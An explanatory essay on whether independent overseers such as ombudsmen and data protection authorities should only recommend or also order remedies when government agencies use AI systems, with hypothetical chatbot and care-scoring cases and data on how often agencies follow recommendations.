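# Recommendation power and binding authority for independent overseers of government AI

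## What an overseer can recommend or order

An ombudsman is a public official who takes complaints about government agencies, investigates them independently, and recommends a remedy when a complaint is justified. The complaints concern maladministration, a loose term for delay, mistakes, unfair treatment and decisions made without giving reasons. Ombudsmen normally cannot give orders, so an agency may lawfully decline their recommendations.

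Overseers are independent of the agencies they examine. They include ombudsmen and the data protection authorities that enforce privacy law. They now handle decisions that software made or shaped, too. In the Australian state of New South Wales, for example, people can complain to the ombudsman if an agency designs or uses an automated system improperly, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Automated decision making systems*.

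### From prosecutor to adviser

The word "ombudsman" is Swedish and means an agent or representative. King Charles XII created the first such office in 1713 while he was in Turkey, after almost thirteen years away from his kingdom. His administration had fallen into disarray, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, and he wanted someone at home who could prosecute judges and officials for neglecting their duties. In 1809, after the Swedes had deposed a later king, a new constitution gave parliament, the Riksdag, its own ombudsman, who was also a prosecutor.

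Axberger (2009), then one of Sweden's ombudsmen, traced in *The Original Recipe* how the office moved from prosecuting officials to criticizing them. An official who admitted to acting unlawfully could accept a public rebuke instead of an indictment. Early rebukes could therefore lead to prosecution if the official objected, largely because a person accused of breaking the law had a right to a trial. The Riksdag approved the practice in stages, and in the 1970s it sharply narrowed officials' criminal liability, after which advice and criticism became the office's main work. The ombudsmen can still prosecute officials who commit crimes by disregarding their duties, according to the list of powers in the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *A Parliamentary agency*.

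Finland copied the office in 1919, Denmark in 1955, and Norway and New Zealand in 1962. Anderson and Stockton, in *Federal Ombudsmen*, credit much of the later spread to the first Danish ombudsman, Stephan Hurwitz, who wrote and lectured about it abroad. They also point out that the post-war ombudsmen could not prosecute anybody and got attention for their findings mainly by reporting them. This was the version of the office that other countries adopted. More than 140 states had an ombudsman at some level of government according to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a set of standards from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law.

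### A complaint from start to finish

New Zealand's complaint procedure is fairly typical. Under the *Ombudsmen Act 1975*, a person can complain orally or in writing. The ombudsman may turn the complaint away if it is trivial, if the person has known about the problem for more than a year, or if an appeal or another adequate remedy is available. Most ombudsmen can also investigate without a complaint. *Comparative Report on Ombuds* (Creutzfeldt, O'Brien and Nowicki, 2021) cites a survey in which ombudsmen lacked this power in only 7 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states. This power matters for automated decisions because a person may never learn that software was involved.

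The ombudsman investigates in private. After notifying the head of the agency, the ombudsman can demand documents, question officials under oath and enter the agency's premises. Wilfully obstructing the investigation is an offence, although the maximum fine is 200 New Zealand dollars. The ombudsman can therefore compel an agency to provide evidence but cannot order a particular outcome.

If the evidence points towards criticism of an agency, the ombudsman must give the agency a chance to respond before reporting. In practice, ombudsmen send the agency a draft or provisional finding. A minister with an interest in the matter can also insist on being consulted. These exchanges take time, but they help the ombudsman catch errors.

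The ombudsman then sends the agency a recommendation with reasons, copies it to the minister, and may ask the agency to report by a set date what it intends to do. If the agency does not act adequately within a reasonable time, the ombudsman can send the report to the Prime Minister and then make a special report to parliament, attaching any reply from the agency. This is the last step in the procedure. Immigration New Zealand notes in its manual that ombudsmen have no legal authority to enforce their recommendations.

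Australia's Attorney-General, R. J. Ellicott, described the same arrangement in the Parliament of Australia's *Ombudsman Bill 1976 Explanatory Memorandum* (1976). The ombudsman's "ultimate sanction" was to be a report to parliament, with the resulting publicity and risk of censure. Creutzfeldt and colleagues write, however, that a public body generally needs a cogent reason to reject an ombudsman's findings, and that bodies follow the recommendations in most cases. Under the Venice Commission's standards, an ombudsman should have a legally enforceable right to a reply within a reasonable time, though that reply may be a refusal.

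### When the agency says no

What happens after that refusal is the simplest way to tell overseers apart, and it works better than their titles do.

A dispute between an agency and an ombudsman moves to ministers, parliament and the press. Much the same is true of auditors, who examine agencies' spending and performance and usually report to the legislature, though some countries have audit courts that can penalise officials. Inspectors general typically watch a single department or programme closely. Most of them also work through reports, and an agency that ignores one is likely to receive another. Australia's Inspector-General of Aged Care (2025) says its role is to "scrutinise, assess and call out" failings in the government's running of aged care.

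A data protection authority in the European Union can order a public body to change or stop its use of personal data, and a body that disagrees must obey or challenge the order in court. Such an order is binding, meaning that it holds unless a court or another named authority sets it aside. Information commissioners deal with access to government documents, and some can order an agency to release a document while others can only recommend it. Courts and appeal tribunals also issue binding orders, and tribunals can replace an agency's decision with their own.

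A few ombudsmen can also issue orders. *The Internal Mechanisms Ombudsman Offices can adopt to improve the Follow-Up* (Sokoni, 2025) describes the case of Zambia, where Sokoni is the Public Protector. The constitution gives the Public Protector the High Court's powers to enforce decisions and to cite for contempt a person or authority that fails to carry them out. Sokoni names South Africa as another exception.

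Most ombudsmen cannot issue binding orders, but in exchange they get wide reach, informality and considerable freedom from litigation. Ellicott explained that tribunals can overrule an agency but hear only specified classes of decision, whereas an ombudsman can look into the whole field of administration. Sokoni adds that the ombudsman cannot ask a court to enforce a non-binding report, nor can the agency ask a court to strike it down. In Zambia, binding power brought judicial scrutiny. Competence is also an old concern. In 1990 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, repeated a warning from the commentary on a model ombudsman law that the ombudsman must not become a "super-administrator" who redoes the specialists' work.

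### Five measures for an AI system

Suppose a benefits agency uses two systems. One is a language-model chatbot that answers claimants' questions on the agency's website. Claimants have 30 days to appeal against a decision, but the chatbot often tells them they have 60. The other is a scoring tool for home care. An assessor visits an older person and fills in a form, the tool turns the answers into a score, and the agency offers its limited places to the highest scorers. The tool counts any question left blank as "no difficulty", so people too ill or confused to finish the interview rank lower.

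Both are invented, but the scoring tool resembles one in Australia, where the government uses an Integrated Assessment Tool to decide what subsidised home care an older person qualifies for. The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). One of the concerns reported in GovTech Review's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman's IAT probe* (2026) is that the rules may prohibit human reviewers from overriding the tool.

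An explanation is the mildest thing an overseer could require, because it changes no result and stops neither system. For the scoring tool, the agency would show a claimant the answers on the form, the score, and how one led to the other. For the chatbot, it would disclose that the answers come from a language model, hand over the transcript, and say where the wrong deadline came from. This helps only people who can use the information, such as a family that spots the blank answers and appeals. Even an explanation can be hard to provide. In the *NSW Submission to Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2023), the NSW Ombudsman told state legislators that it is not yet clear what counts as a reason for an AI-generated decision. Agencies may also have no legal duty to tell people whether or how they automated a decision.

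An individual override replaces the automated result in one person's case without changing the system. Suppose a daughter complains that her mother, who has dementia, ranks 300th for care because her form was half empty. Staff fill in the missing answers, and the mother moves up to 40th. Other people wait a little longer because the number of places is fixed, and the ranks of others with half-empty forms remain uncorrected. The chatbot makes no decision to override, so the remedy has to address the harm it caused. The agency can do this by accepting an appeal that arrived on day 45, if the statute allows late appeals.

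A reconfiguration order changes a system's inputs, thresholds or instructions, or the point at which a human checks the result. The agency might program the scoring tool to withhold a score until someone has telephoned the family about the blanks. This helps everyone who submits an incomplete form from then on, but people already on the list benefit only if the order also requires the agency to score them again, which is easy to leave out. Engineers can write the correct deadline into the chatbot's instructions, but a language model may still get it wrong when a claimant words the question oddly, so it would be safer to send every question about deadlines to a fixed page. The interruption is usually brief, mostly for rewriting and testing, though any change to a ranking also moves people who had no objection to it.

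Under a suspension order, the agency stops using the system for a time or until it meets certain conditions. Suspending the chatbot lengthens telephone queues but stops it from giving people false deadlines. Suspending the scoring tool is more serious, because the agency still has to decide who receives care. If it has no manual procedure ready, offers stop and people are left waiting, including everyone the tool had scored correctly. The effect of a suspension depends on what the system was doing. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that in July 2024 the head of Australia's employment department paused decisions to cancel job seekers' benefits after learning that an automated process had been making them unlawfully. No overseer ordered that pause. It immediately spared people a loss of income, whereas pausing offers of care would delay help for people who need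 it.

When a system is permanently withdrawn, the agency loses what it spent on it and any prospect of a repaired version. Replacing the chatbot may take little more than a better web page, but replacing the scoring tool means finding another way to choose between people who all need care, and that method will have its own faults. Withdrawal by itself does nothing for past cases, such as those of claimants who have already missed their deadline.

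These measures range from mild to strong according to how much of the system they affect, but stronger measures do not always cost more. Switching off the chatbot for a week, for example, could well be cheaper than fixing it.

Each of the five measures can be a recommendation or a binding order. New Zealand's ombudsmen can already recommend that an agency give reasons, cancel or vary a decision, or alter a practice, and the list in the Parliament of Australia's *Ombudsman Act 1976* (1976) is nearly the same. These powers correspond closely to explanation, override and reconfiguration. Suspension and withdrawal fit under the general clause at the end of each list, which covers any other step the ombudsman thinks necessary. An ombudsman can therefore recommend switching off the scoring tool, but the agency can keep it running unless legislators have given some overseer the power to order otherwise.

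### One fault, many cases

Automation can spread an error across many cases quickly and routinely. A careless official affects only their own files, though bad instructions from head office could always spread an error further. From January 2016 to March 2019, Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines in New South Wales, used software to issue high volumes of garnishee orders every day, which oblige banks to hand over money from debtors' accounts. According to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*, no authorised official made the judgement that the law required before each order was issued, so the same legal fault recurred for more than three years. The NSW Ombudsman found that many of the people who lost money were already in financial trouble.

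A repeated fault can be hard to notice. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that the unlawful cancellations Australia's employment department paused in 2024 had affected 1,009 people, in a system that handled payments for around 740,000. Both Australian cases mainly involved fixed rules in software. A trained model can be less consistent. The hypothetical chatbot might give one claimant the right deadline and the next claimant the wrong one, which makes the fault harder to find and harder to be sure of having removed.

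When a dispute concerns one file, six months of negotiation prolong one person's trouble. If it concerns a scoring tool that misranks 20 people a week, about 520 more people are misranked during the same six months of drafts, replies and reminders.

Remedies spread in the same way. To correct a bad habit among 200 caseworkers, an agency has to retrain them all and then check that the training worked, whereas it can correct the scoring tool with one software change that applies to every later assessment. A single order about a system can therefore do more good than hundreds of orders about individuals. It can also do more harm, because if an overseer misunderstands the tool and orders the wrong change, the tool will misrank people just as fast as it did with the original fault.

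When an agency's decisions come from or depend on an AI system, is it enough for an independent office to investigate, recommend and publish? Or should that office be able to order the agency to change the system, suspend it, or overrule it in one person's case?

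## Arguments for persuasion and for command

Ombudsmen have mostly defended having only the power to recommend. Emily O'Reilly, who was ombudsman in Ireland and then for the European Union, spoke of a "mandate of influence, not of sanction". Creutzfeldt and colleagues quote the phrase alongside a warning that binding powers could make an ombudsman more legalistic and less able to settle complaints informally. People who disagree tend to start from cases in which the complainant was right but received no remedy.

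### What an overseer gains by only recommending

One argument for persuasion is that agencies disclose more to an investigator who cannot give them orders. In *Submission of Evidence on the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsperson Bill*, the legal scholar Brian Thompson urged the Northern Ireland Assembly to keep the ombudsman's remedies as recommendations. He attached a 2008 article, written with Richard Kirkham and Trevor Buck, which reports that a Welsh ombudsman told MPs a power of compulsion would be "overkill" and might jeopardise a generally cooperative relationship. An official who expects an investigation to end in an order has reason to answer only the questions asked, as an opposing party in a lawsuit would. Documents about a care-scoring tool, for example, would show how the software turns answers into points, but not that assessors skip the second page of the form because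 the tablet freezes. An overseer would learn that only if someone volunteered it.

New Zealand's ombudsmen have both kinds of power, so their experience offers a rough check. They can only recommend a remedy for an ordinary complaint, but their decisions on releasing official information bind an agency unless the Cabinet vetoes them. In *New Zealand's Ombudsmen Legislation*, the public lawyer Mai Chen (2010) writes that the binding power causes friction with departments, which makes it harder to persuade them about anything else. Chen does not measure this effect.

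One of Chen's own cases offers some support for both persuasion and command. In 2004 the ombudsman Mel Smith reported that the Department of Labour had withheld information during an inquiry into a request from the Leader of the Opposition's office. A leaked log recorded an official's remark that everyone had agreed to "lie in unison". The inquiry concerned official information, where the ombudsman's powers were strongest, so the case fits the worry that stronger powers create friction. But a leak exposed the department, and Smith then questioned officials under oath, so goodwill had little to do with the outcome.

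An overseer with only advisory power may not get prompt answers either. In an ordinary complaint that Chen describes, the organisation took five months to answer the ombudsman's first questions, while the complainant, whose institution had lost public funding, struggled to keep the business going. The two sides settled after 15 months. Under the Venice Commission's standards, an ombudsman should have a legally enforceable right to all relevant documents and databases, including confidential ones. An overseer of AI systems would need that right whether or not it could give orders. The claim about openness therefore applies to things like the frozen tablet, which no request for documents would reveal.

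Informality depends more directly on the lack of power. Ombudsmen charge nothing, so people who cannot afford the courts can use them, as the Council of Europe points out. The investigator builds the case, so the complainant does not have to. If the outcome could bind the agency, the agency would want a defendant's protections, such as cross-examination and an appeal. Kirkham, Thompson and Buck answer that agencies already comment on draft reports and can ask a court to review the legality of a final one. They add that nobody needs an appeal against a report that cannot be enforced, but that argument no longer applies once the report becomes an order.

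People who favour binding powers concede part of this. Battell and Pender (2016), in *Independent Evaluation of the Canadian Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments’ (OBSI)*, recommended binding awards against private firms, but named more formal procedure and more detailed investigation as the greatest risk. Chen's New Zealand figures for 2008/2009 are weak evidence for the same concern. Ordinary complaints took 59 days on average, and complaints under the Official Information Act took 97. However, complaints under the parallel law for local councils took only 61. Requests to central government for documents also often come from journalists and opposition politicians, whom a department might resist whatever the ombudsman's powers.

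Another argument for recommendation power is that it can address conduct that is lawful but unfair. Thompson stresses that maladministration ranges from breaches of the law to minor shortcomings. The benefits chatbot may break no statute when it tells a claimant the wrong deadline, but an ombudsman can still say that the agency treated the claimant badly and should accept the late appeal. A recommendation has to convince a reasonable reader, but an order has to survive in court, where a judge will ask which rule the agency broke. Overseers with binding powers might therefore focus on illegal conduct and lose interest in conduct that is only unfair.

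That drift is avoidable, at least in finance. Ombudsmen in Britain, Australia and New Zealand can bind financial firms, and Battell and Pender describe the usual test as what is fair in the circumstances, taking into account the law and good industry practice. A legislature could write a similar test for public bodies. Its effects would be harder to contain, because an award against a bank moves money from the bank to its customer, while an order to give one person home care sooner moves someone else down the waiting list.

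An overseer whose recommendations bind no one can also propose far-reaching changes. After the New Zealand government sprayed parts of Auckland and Hamilton with insecticide to wipe out invasive moths, Smith recommended in 2007 that parliament consider changing the biosecurity law so that a court could examine such programmes independently. Few legislators would let an ombudsman order a change in the law. In the home-care example, an overseer could likewise say that the ranking matters so much only because the government pays for too few places. But an office that can issue some orders can still recommend everything else, so the argument depends on the further claim that order powers would change the office's habits, perhaps by drawing its staff towards the cases it could win.

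Thompson's own argument counts against making complainants enforce an ombudsman's findings themselves, but not against orders that the overseer enforces. In Northern Ireland, a complainant whom the ombudsman had vindicated could sue certain public bodies, such as councils, in the county court, and the bill would have extended this to government departments. Thompson objected that this sent people who had already been through one process to start another, when the ombudsman could lay a special report before the Assembly at no cost to them. Nobody had used the power for almost 30 years, and earlier cases had overwhelmingly concerned public employment. The long disuse is hard to interpret, however, since Thompson allowed that the threat of court might deter agencies from refusing to comply.

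### The complainant who was right

Although Thompson opposes legal enforcement, Kirkham, Thompson and Buck state the principle behind it in their 2008 article. They argue that a fair process requires an independent person to have the final say on whether a complaint is justified. Otherwise the body that made the mistake judges its own conduct. A right to a proper assessment gives people little protection if the agency that botched the assessment has to agree before anything happens.

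This principle concerns who decides whether the agency did wrong, not who decides what to do about it. A British pensions dispute illustrates the difference. Many people had lost money when their employers' pension schemes were wound up, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that official leaflets about such schemes had been inaccurate, incomplete and potentially misleading. The Department for Work and Pensions rejected the finding, and four of those affected went to court. In 2007 a High Court judge held that the department had to accept findings unless it could show that they were flawed or irrational, were peripheral, or had been overtaken by fresh evidence. The Court of Appeal set a looser test, allowing the department to reject a finding if it had cogent reasons, but held that it had none for rejecting the one about the leaflets. The court told the department to reconsider its response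 but did not order it to pay anyone.

A legislature could follow that pattern for AI by making an overseer's findings binding while leaving the remedy to the agency. The agency would have to accept a finding that its scoring tool ranks people with half-empty forms too low. This addresses the objection to an agency judging its own case, but it does not move the mother with dementia up from 300th place.

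The power to give orders also affects what happens before anyone refuses. The ombudsman that Battell and Pender evaluated, known as OBSI, hears investors' complaints against private Canadian firms. It can recommend compensation and publish the name of a firm that will not pay. In 2015 it found that compensation was due in 131 cases, leaving aside a backlog from the financial crisis. In 18% of them the investor received less than OBSI had recommended, by an average of more than 41,000 Canadian dollars. Some firms treated the recommended sum as a ceiling and bargained down from it. OBSI had named 18 firms since 2011, and six were still refusing to pay at the end of 2015. Ten investors who had accepted less answered a survey, and most said they had caved in. The OSC Investor Advisory Panel (2016) said the evaluation confirmed its earlier concerns, but the panel represents investors at Ontario's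 securities regulator, so its agreement was to be expected.

Simple reluctance to pay explains only some of the low offers. The most common reason was disagreement over how much of the loss was the investor's own responsibility. In 4 of 43 cases, the firm's insurer would not cover a voluntary settlement. That alone can make a recommendation harder to follow than an order, and an agency's finance officers might similarly object to a payment that no law requires.

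Supporters of binding powers often make the stronger claim that an overseer who expects a refusal asks for less in the first place. The Canadian figures do not show this. The evaluators judged OBSI's decisions fair and in line with those of its counterparts abroad, so the discount came afterwards, during negotiation. If an overseer did ask for less in advance, this would be very hard to detect, and it would raise the overseer's acceptance rate because agencies agree more readily to modest requests. Chen denies that New Zealand's ombudsmen win acceptance by making soft recommendations, and gives several examples of substantial ones. But the Chief Ombudsman at the time had made one formal recommendation in three years. The office resolved most complaints informally, and an outsider cannot compare what those complainants received with what they deserved.

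Private firms are also an imperfect model for a government agency. A firm keeps whatever it does not pay, while officials spend public money and can be called before a parliamentary committee to explain a refusal. Both differences suggest that agencies would comply more readily than firms do. But an agency may be more afraid of setting a precedent, because if it concedes to one family that blank answers distorted a score, every other family with a half-empty form can ask for the same. Battell and Pender add that firms in other countries cooperate well with ombudsmen who can bind them, but they heard this from the ombudsman schemes themselves. Those schemes are also backed by regulators that can stop a firm trading, a power no regulator has over a benefits agency.

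### Who answers for an order

Binding a ministry raises a question of democratic accountability that binding a bank does not. Parliament votes the money for home care, ministers decide how many places it will buy, and the scoring tool ranks applicants. If an overseer orders the agency to telephone every family whose form came back incomplete, the agency has to pay staff to make the calls, and the money may come out of the care budget. If the overseer goes further and orders the agency to give dementia more weight, people with severe arthritis wait longer. The minister still has to answer in parliament for the waiting list, but can now truthfully say that the overseer ordered the change.

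Voters cannot hold an independent overseer to account. Under the Venice Commission's standards, an ombudsman takes instructions from nobody, preferably serves a single term of at least seven years, and can lose the job only on narrow grounds such as incapacity or misconduct. These protections make sense for someone who criticizes the government but are harder to defend for someone who redirects its spending. The standards also say that parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, which gives the office some democratic backing at the outset but gives voters no way to object later.

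The objection is weaker if parliament grants the power. Kirkham, Thompson and Buck write that an ombudsman should not override a public body's discretion "in the absence of specific legislative authority", because recommendations can cost money and disrupt services. A statute could supply that authority, and a later parliament could repeal it. But a general permission to issue orders does not mean parliament has approved any particular order about home care.

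Political pressure can get an ombudsman's recommendation followed without binding authority. In the 1960s the British government refused compensation to former prisoners of the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. The ombudsman found maladministration, MPs pressed the matter, and the Foreign Secretary agreed to pay while still disputing part of the finding. Political pressure can also fail when MPs vote by party, as they did in 1975, when the government won a House of Commons vote on its response to an ombudsman's report about Court Line, a failed travel company. The committee that examined such reports when Kirkham, Thompson and Buck were writing also had a majority from the governing party. Ministers who say that parliament should decide may therefore, in practice, be leaving the decision to their own party colleagues.

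Defenders of orders point out that judges are unelected too, and that their rulings often cost governments money and upset policies. But courts usually stop short of what a reconfiguration order would do. In the pensions case, the court sent the department back to reconsider. Chen notes that judicial review in New Zealand ends with a declaration or a quashed decision, without compensation, and that judges defer to agencies with specialist knowledge. A court might well rule that the scoring tool was unlawful, but it would not normally write the new scoring rules. The comparison with courts therefore supports an overseer who stops an unlawful system and sends the matter back, but gives much less support to one who specifies the replacement.

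Another reply is to let overseers issue binding orders only against illegality or proven error. Orders against illegality are easier to justify. For example, when software in New South Wales issued garnishee orders without the official judgement that the law required, an order to stop would have applied a rule that parliament had already made. Under this limit, however, overseers could only make recommendations about unfair but lawful practices.

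Proven error is hard to act on, because every method of ranking people makes mistakes. If the scoring tool misplaces 5 people in 100 and human assessors used to misplace 8, proof that the tool errs is no reason to switch it off. An overseer could still order the agency to fix an error that has an obvious correction, such as a wrong date of birth. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable and whose errors matter most, and the minister might expect to make that decision instead of the overseer.

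Another argument for binding authority is that no elected official chose the system's policy. Parliament never voted to treat an unanswered question as "no difficulty", and the minister may never have heard of the rule. A contractor may have picked it as a default. If an overseer orders the agency to change it, it is hard to see what democratic decision the order overrides. This seems right, but it shows only that the contractor had no authority to set the policy, not that the overseer has that authority. It supports an order to stop using the default until someone accountable has made the choice. The argument fails if the minister knew about the default and approved the scoring rules in writing.

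### Approval before use

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes putting the democratic decision at the start. Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents that rely on human oversight, meaning that an official checks or can overrule an algorithm's individual results. Green found that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably, so the requirement makes systems look more legitimate than they are.

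Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the use crosses no fundamental line, that the decision does not need more individual discretion than an algorithm can provide, and that tests support the algorithm's accuracy and fairness. If the agency intended staff to check the results, it would need evidence that people can do so, from experiments first with lay people and then with the practitioners who would do the job. It would then have to publish the report and win approval from the public or an elected body. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish the proposal, take comments and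 respond to them, as they do for new regulations.

An approved report would give an overseer specific terms to enforce. For example, a council might accept the scoring tool because a report says that 2% of forms come back incomplete and that staff telephone those families. If 15% came back incomplete a year later and nobody telephoned, the overseer could order staff to resume the calls. That order would enforce the terms on which elected councillors agreed to the tool, so the objection about unelected power would be much weaker. The same applies to a chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying model after approval, because the tests in the report then describe a system that the agency no longer runs.

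Green expects the agency itself to monitor a system after adopting it, for instance by tracking which results staff override and checking for racial disparities. An overseer would still have to find the departures that the agency missed or preferred not to report, and deal with the cases of people whose results were wrong even though the system worked as approved. Systems already running when the rule took effect would also need attention.

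Prior approval can also limit an overseer's power to give orders. If the report stated that blanks count as "no difficulty", and the councillors voted for the tool anyway, an order to change that rule would overturn a decision by elected officials. The overseer could then enforce a higher law, if one applied, or go back to recommending. The strength of this argument depends largely on how carefully councillors read such reports, and they could easily miss a line about missing answers.

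### Where enforcing the law turns into making policy

The democratic objection is strong against orders that choose between lawful policies but weak against orders that apply a rule the legislature has made. The care-scoring tool offers a clear example at each extreme. Suppose the home-care statute requires the agency to assess each applicant's needs before ranking anyone. An order to stop scoring unanswered questions would enforce the statute. An order to rank a widow living alone ahead of a man whose exhausted wife still looks after him would be a policy choice, because the statute does not mention living arrangements.

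To obey the lawful order, the agency has to replace "no difficulty" with another way of scoring blank answers, and each option has problems. It could telephone the families, but with 20 incomplete forms a week and an hour for each, that would take about half of one employee's time and delay every score. It could count each blank as severe difficulty, which takes almost no work but ranks a fairly healthy man who skipped a page above a woman who described her problems accurately. Families would soon learn to leave questions out. It could fill each gap with the average answer, which would still understate the needs of people too ill to finish the interview. Or it could set incomplete forms aside until someone has time for them, which would leave the sickest applicants without a rank.

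The statute rules out the original default and perhaps the last option, because a person with no rank gets no offer. It does not determine which of the other three to use. Under each, different people would get care, at a different cost, so an overseer who picked one would be allocating places even if they wanted only to enforce the law.

An overseer can partly avoid that choice by ordering a result and leaving the method to the agency. It might require the agency to ensure within 60 days that no applicant ranks lower because of an unanswered question. It could also recommend telephoning the families, which the agency could decline to do. The court did something similar in the pensions case, and this approach leaves the costly decisions to people who answer to a minister. Some proposals go further and let ministers publicly set an order aside.

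But the agency may miss the deadline, or may adopt the average answer and claim that this solves the problem. The overseer must then specify a method after all, suspend the tool, or drop the matter. Suspending the tool can delay care for people it had ranked correctly, so it isn't neutral even though it picks no new rule. After the first order in a dispute, it is therefore hard to keep legal orders separate from political ones.

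### What each side should expect to see

Agencies accept most recommendations, which is consistent with both positions. Supporters of persuasion take this as evidence that persuasion works, while supporters of binding orders can answer that overseers may be asking for what they expect to get. The two sides disagree about cases where compliance is expensive or embarrassing. If persuasion is enough, agencies should make expensive changes to whole systems nearly as often as they apologise or reopen a single file, even if the changes take longer. If it is not, refusals and half-measures should be concentrated among the expensive changes, and what agencies do should fall short of what they say they accept.

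Defenders of persuasion should also expect binding powers to have drawbacks. If they are right, an office that gains these powers will find that agencies hand over less information without a formal demand, bring in lawyers earlier and challenge more of its decisions in court. Complaints will take longer, and the office will spend less effort on conduct that is unfair but lawful. Defenders of command expect complainants to receive more of what the office says they are due, and the office to start asking for things it had previously thought it had no chance of getting. South Africa, where the Public Protector's remedies can be binding, is one place to look for either pattern.

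One argument for binding orders is that they should shorten the time a faulty AI system harms people. This benefit would matter little if agencies challenged the orders in court and the system stayed on during the litigation, or if hurried overseers often stopped systems that were working better than the alternative.

The democratic objection can be tested too. If it is sound, we should expect overseers' orders to regularly extend beyond breaches of law to budgets and priorities, and courts to strike down some orders for that reason. We should also expect ministers to blame the overseer for unpopular results, and governments to respond by cutting its powers. If the replies are sound, we should expect most orders to rest on a rule the agency had already broken, and agencies to usually be able to comply without asking parliament for more money.

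## How often agencies follow recommendations

Many ombudsmen publish a figure for how often agencies follow their recommendations, and it is usually high. Some of these figures are acceptance rates, the share of recommendations that agencies say they agree with. Others are implementation rates, the share that agencies have carried out. An agency can accept a recommendation just by writing a letter, so acceptance rates can be high even when agencies change little.

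### What EU institutions accept

The European Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and about 60% of the inquiries it opened in 2025 concerned the European Commission. It makes three kinds of proposal: solution proposals to settle individual complaints, suggestions for improving how an institution works, and formal recommendations after a finding of maladministration. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines the acceptance rate as the share of these proposals that received a positive reply. Institutions have up to six months to act on a suggestion, so the report's rate covers cases closed in 2024.

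In those cases the institutions accepted 70 of 97 proposals of all kinds (72%), against a target of 80% (European Ombudsman, 2026). They accepted 89% of solution proposals and 78% of suggestions, so the rate for formal recommendations must have been below 72%. The Ombudsman called the responses to recommendations "disappointing" but did not give a separate figure.

The published percentages do not show how many formal recommendations the institutions accepted, but they do set an upper limit. The institutions accepted at most 13 if 25 of the 97 proposals were formal recommendations, and at most 5 if only 15 were.

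The office gave a full breakdown for cases closed in 2019, in the European Ombudsman's *Putting it Right?* (2020).

| Type of proposal | Accepted, cases closed in 2019 | Accepted, cases closed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution proposals | 6 of 10 (60%) | 89% |
| Suggestions | 77 of 83 (93%) | 78% |
| Formal recommendations | 10 of 25 (40%) | no separate figure |
| All proposals | 93 of 118 (79%) | 70 of 97 (72%) |

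The Commission accepted 3 of its 13 formal recommendations in 2019, while the other institutions accepted 7 of 12. The office says that positions have often hardened by the time it makes a formal finding. Institutions that are willing to change tend to do so earlier, so formal recommendations go mostly to those that have already resisted. The combined acceptance rate of 40% is therefore a fairly good guide to how an institution responds after resisting, but a poor guide to how it would answer an ordinary request.

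The European figures are only a rough test of whether institutions resist wider changes more than individual remedies. Institutions followed suggestions, which aim at wider improvements, much more often than solution proposals in 2019 but less often in 2024. The 2019 comparison includes only ten solution proposals, and many suggestions take little effort to carry out.

Cases that the office classes as publicly important may be a better test. Institutions accepted 67% of proposals in such cases closed in 2024, five points below the overall rate. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2025) gives 83% for 2023, one point above the overall rate, and 75% for 2022, six points below it. Institutions may accept proposals slightly less often in important cases, but with fewer than 100 proposals in 2024, a handful of replies can produce a gap of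 that size.

### How a reply becomes a success

In the EU, the ombudsman's own staff decide which replies are positive. Ambri (2024) asked the office for the data behind its acceptance rates on behalf of the news outlet The New Arab (*Source data used to calculate acceptance rate of Ombudsman's recommendations*). The office released a table of its "internal assessment" of each institution's follow-up. Some assessments were still pending, and the table left out six cases from 2023 in which the inquiry was still open.

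This is better than letting institutions grade themselves, but the rate is one of the office's performance targets, so the office is also grading its own effectiveness. It is reasonable to leave out suggestions that institutions have not yet answered, but doing so may inflate the rate if institutions that mean to refuse take longer to reply. The office left out eight such suggestions in the 2019 count.

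To avoid counting the same dispute twice, the office also left out a 2019 solution proposal that it had followed with a formal recommendation. This made little difference to the total. But if the office generally does this, the rate for solutions excludes proposals that failed and then became recommendations, which makes early, informal proposals look more successful than they are.

The rate also depends on what the office counts as one proposal. A 2019 inquiry into Commission staff who moved to private firms produced 25 suggestions, more than a fifth of all the proposals that year. The Commission accepted 21. A year earlier, it had rejected two recommendations and four of five suggestions about a former Commission President's new job. The office attributes the improvement to influence that built up over time, which may be right. The Commission may also have found procedural changes, such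 as asking departing staff for more detail about their new employer, easier to accept than criticism of how it had treated its former president.

Some proposals require very little of an agency. The European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026) describes the ombudsman's 2024 work on the Commission's use of AI in decision-making. The ombudsman encouraged the Commission to reflect on what it should publish about future AI projects and to consider consulting the public before adopting powerful new tools. The Commission could agree to both without altering any system. This may be sensible advice about tools that do not exist yet, but agreeing to it would not show that the Commission would also switch off a tool it relies on.

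Agencies can also accept a recommendation too late for the yearly rate to include it. The Commission at first refused to create a specific procedure for appointing its Secretary-General, its most senior official, but introduced one in late 2019. In 2025 the ombudsman praised the Commission for new measures on tobacco lobbying, which had been the subject of a major inquiry by the office in 2016. A yearly rate therefore understates what persuasion eventually achieves. But if the home-care tool that misranks 20 people a week took nine years to fix, it would misrank more than 9,000 people in that time.

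### From agreement to action in Australia

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman also checks what agencies did after agreeing to its recommendations. *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022) follows up ten reports the office published between July 2019 and June 2021. Anderson was by then the ombudsman for both the national government and the Australian Capital Territory, so the reports cover agencies of both.

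The office made 77 recommendations in its reports, and agencies accepted 73 of them, or 95%. At the follow-up, agencies had fully implemented 32, partly implemented 35 and not implemented 6. Those fully implemented were 44% of the accepted recommendations and 42% of all 77.

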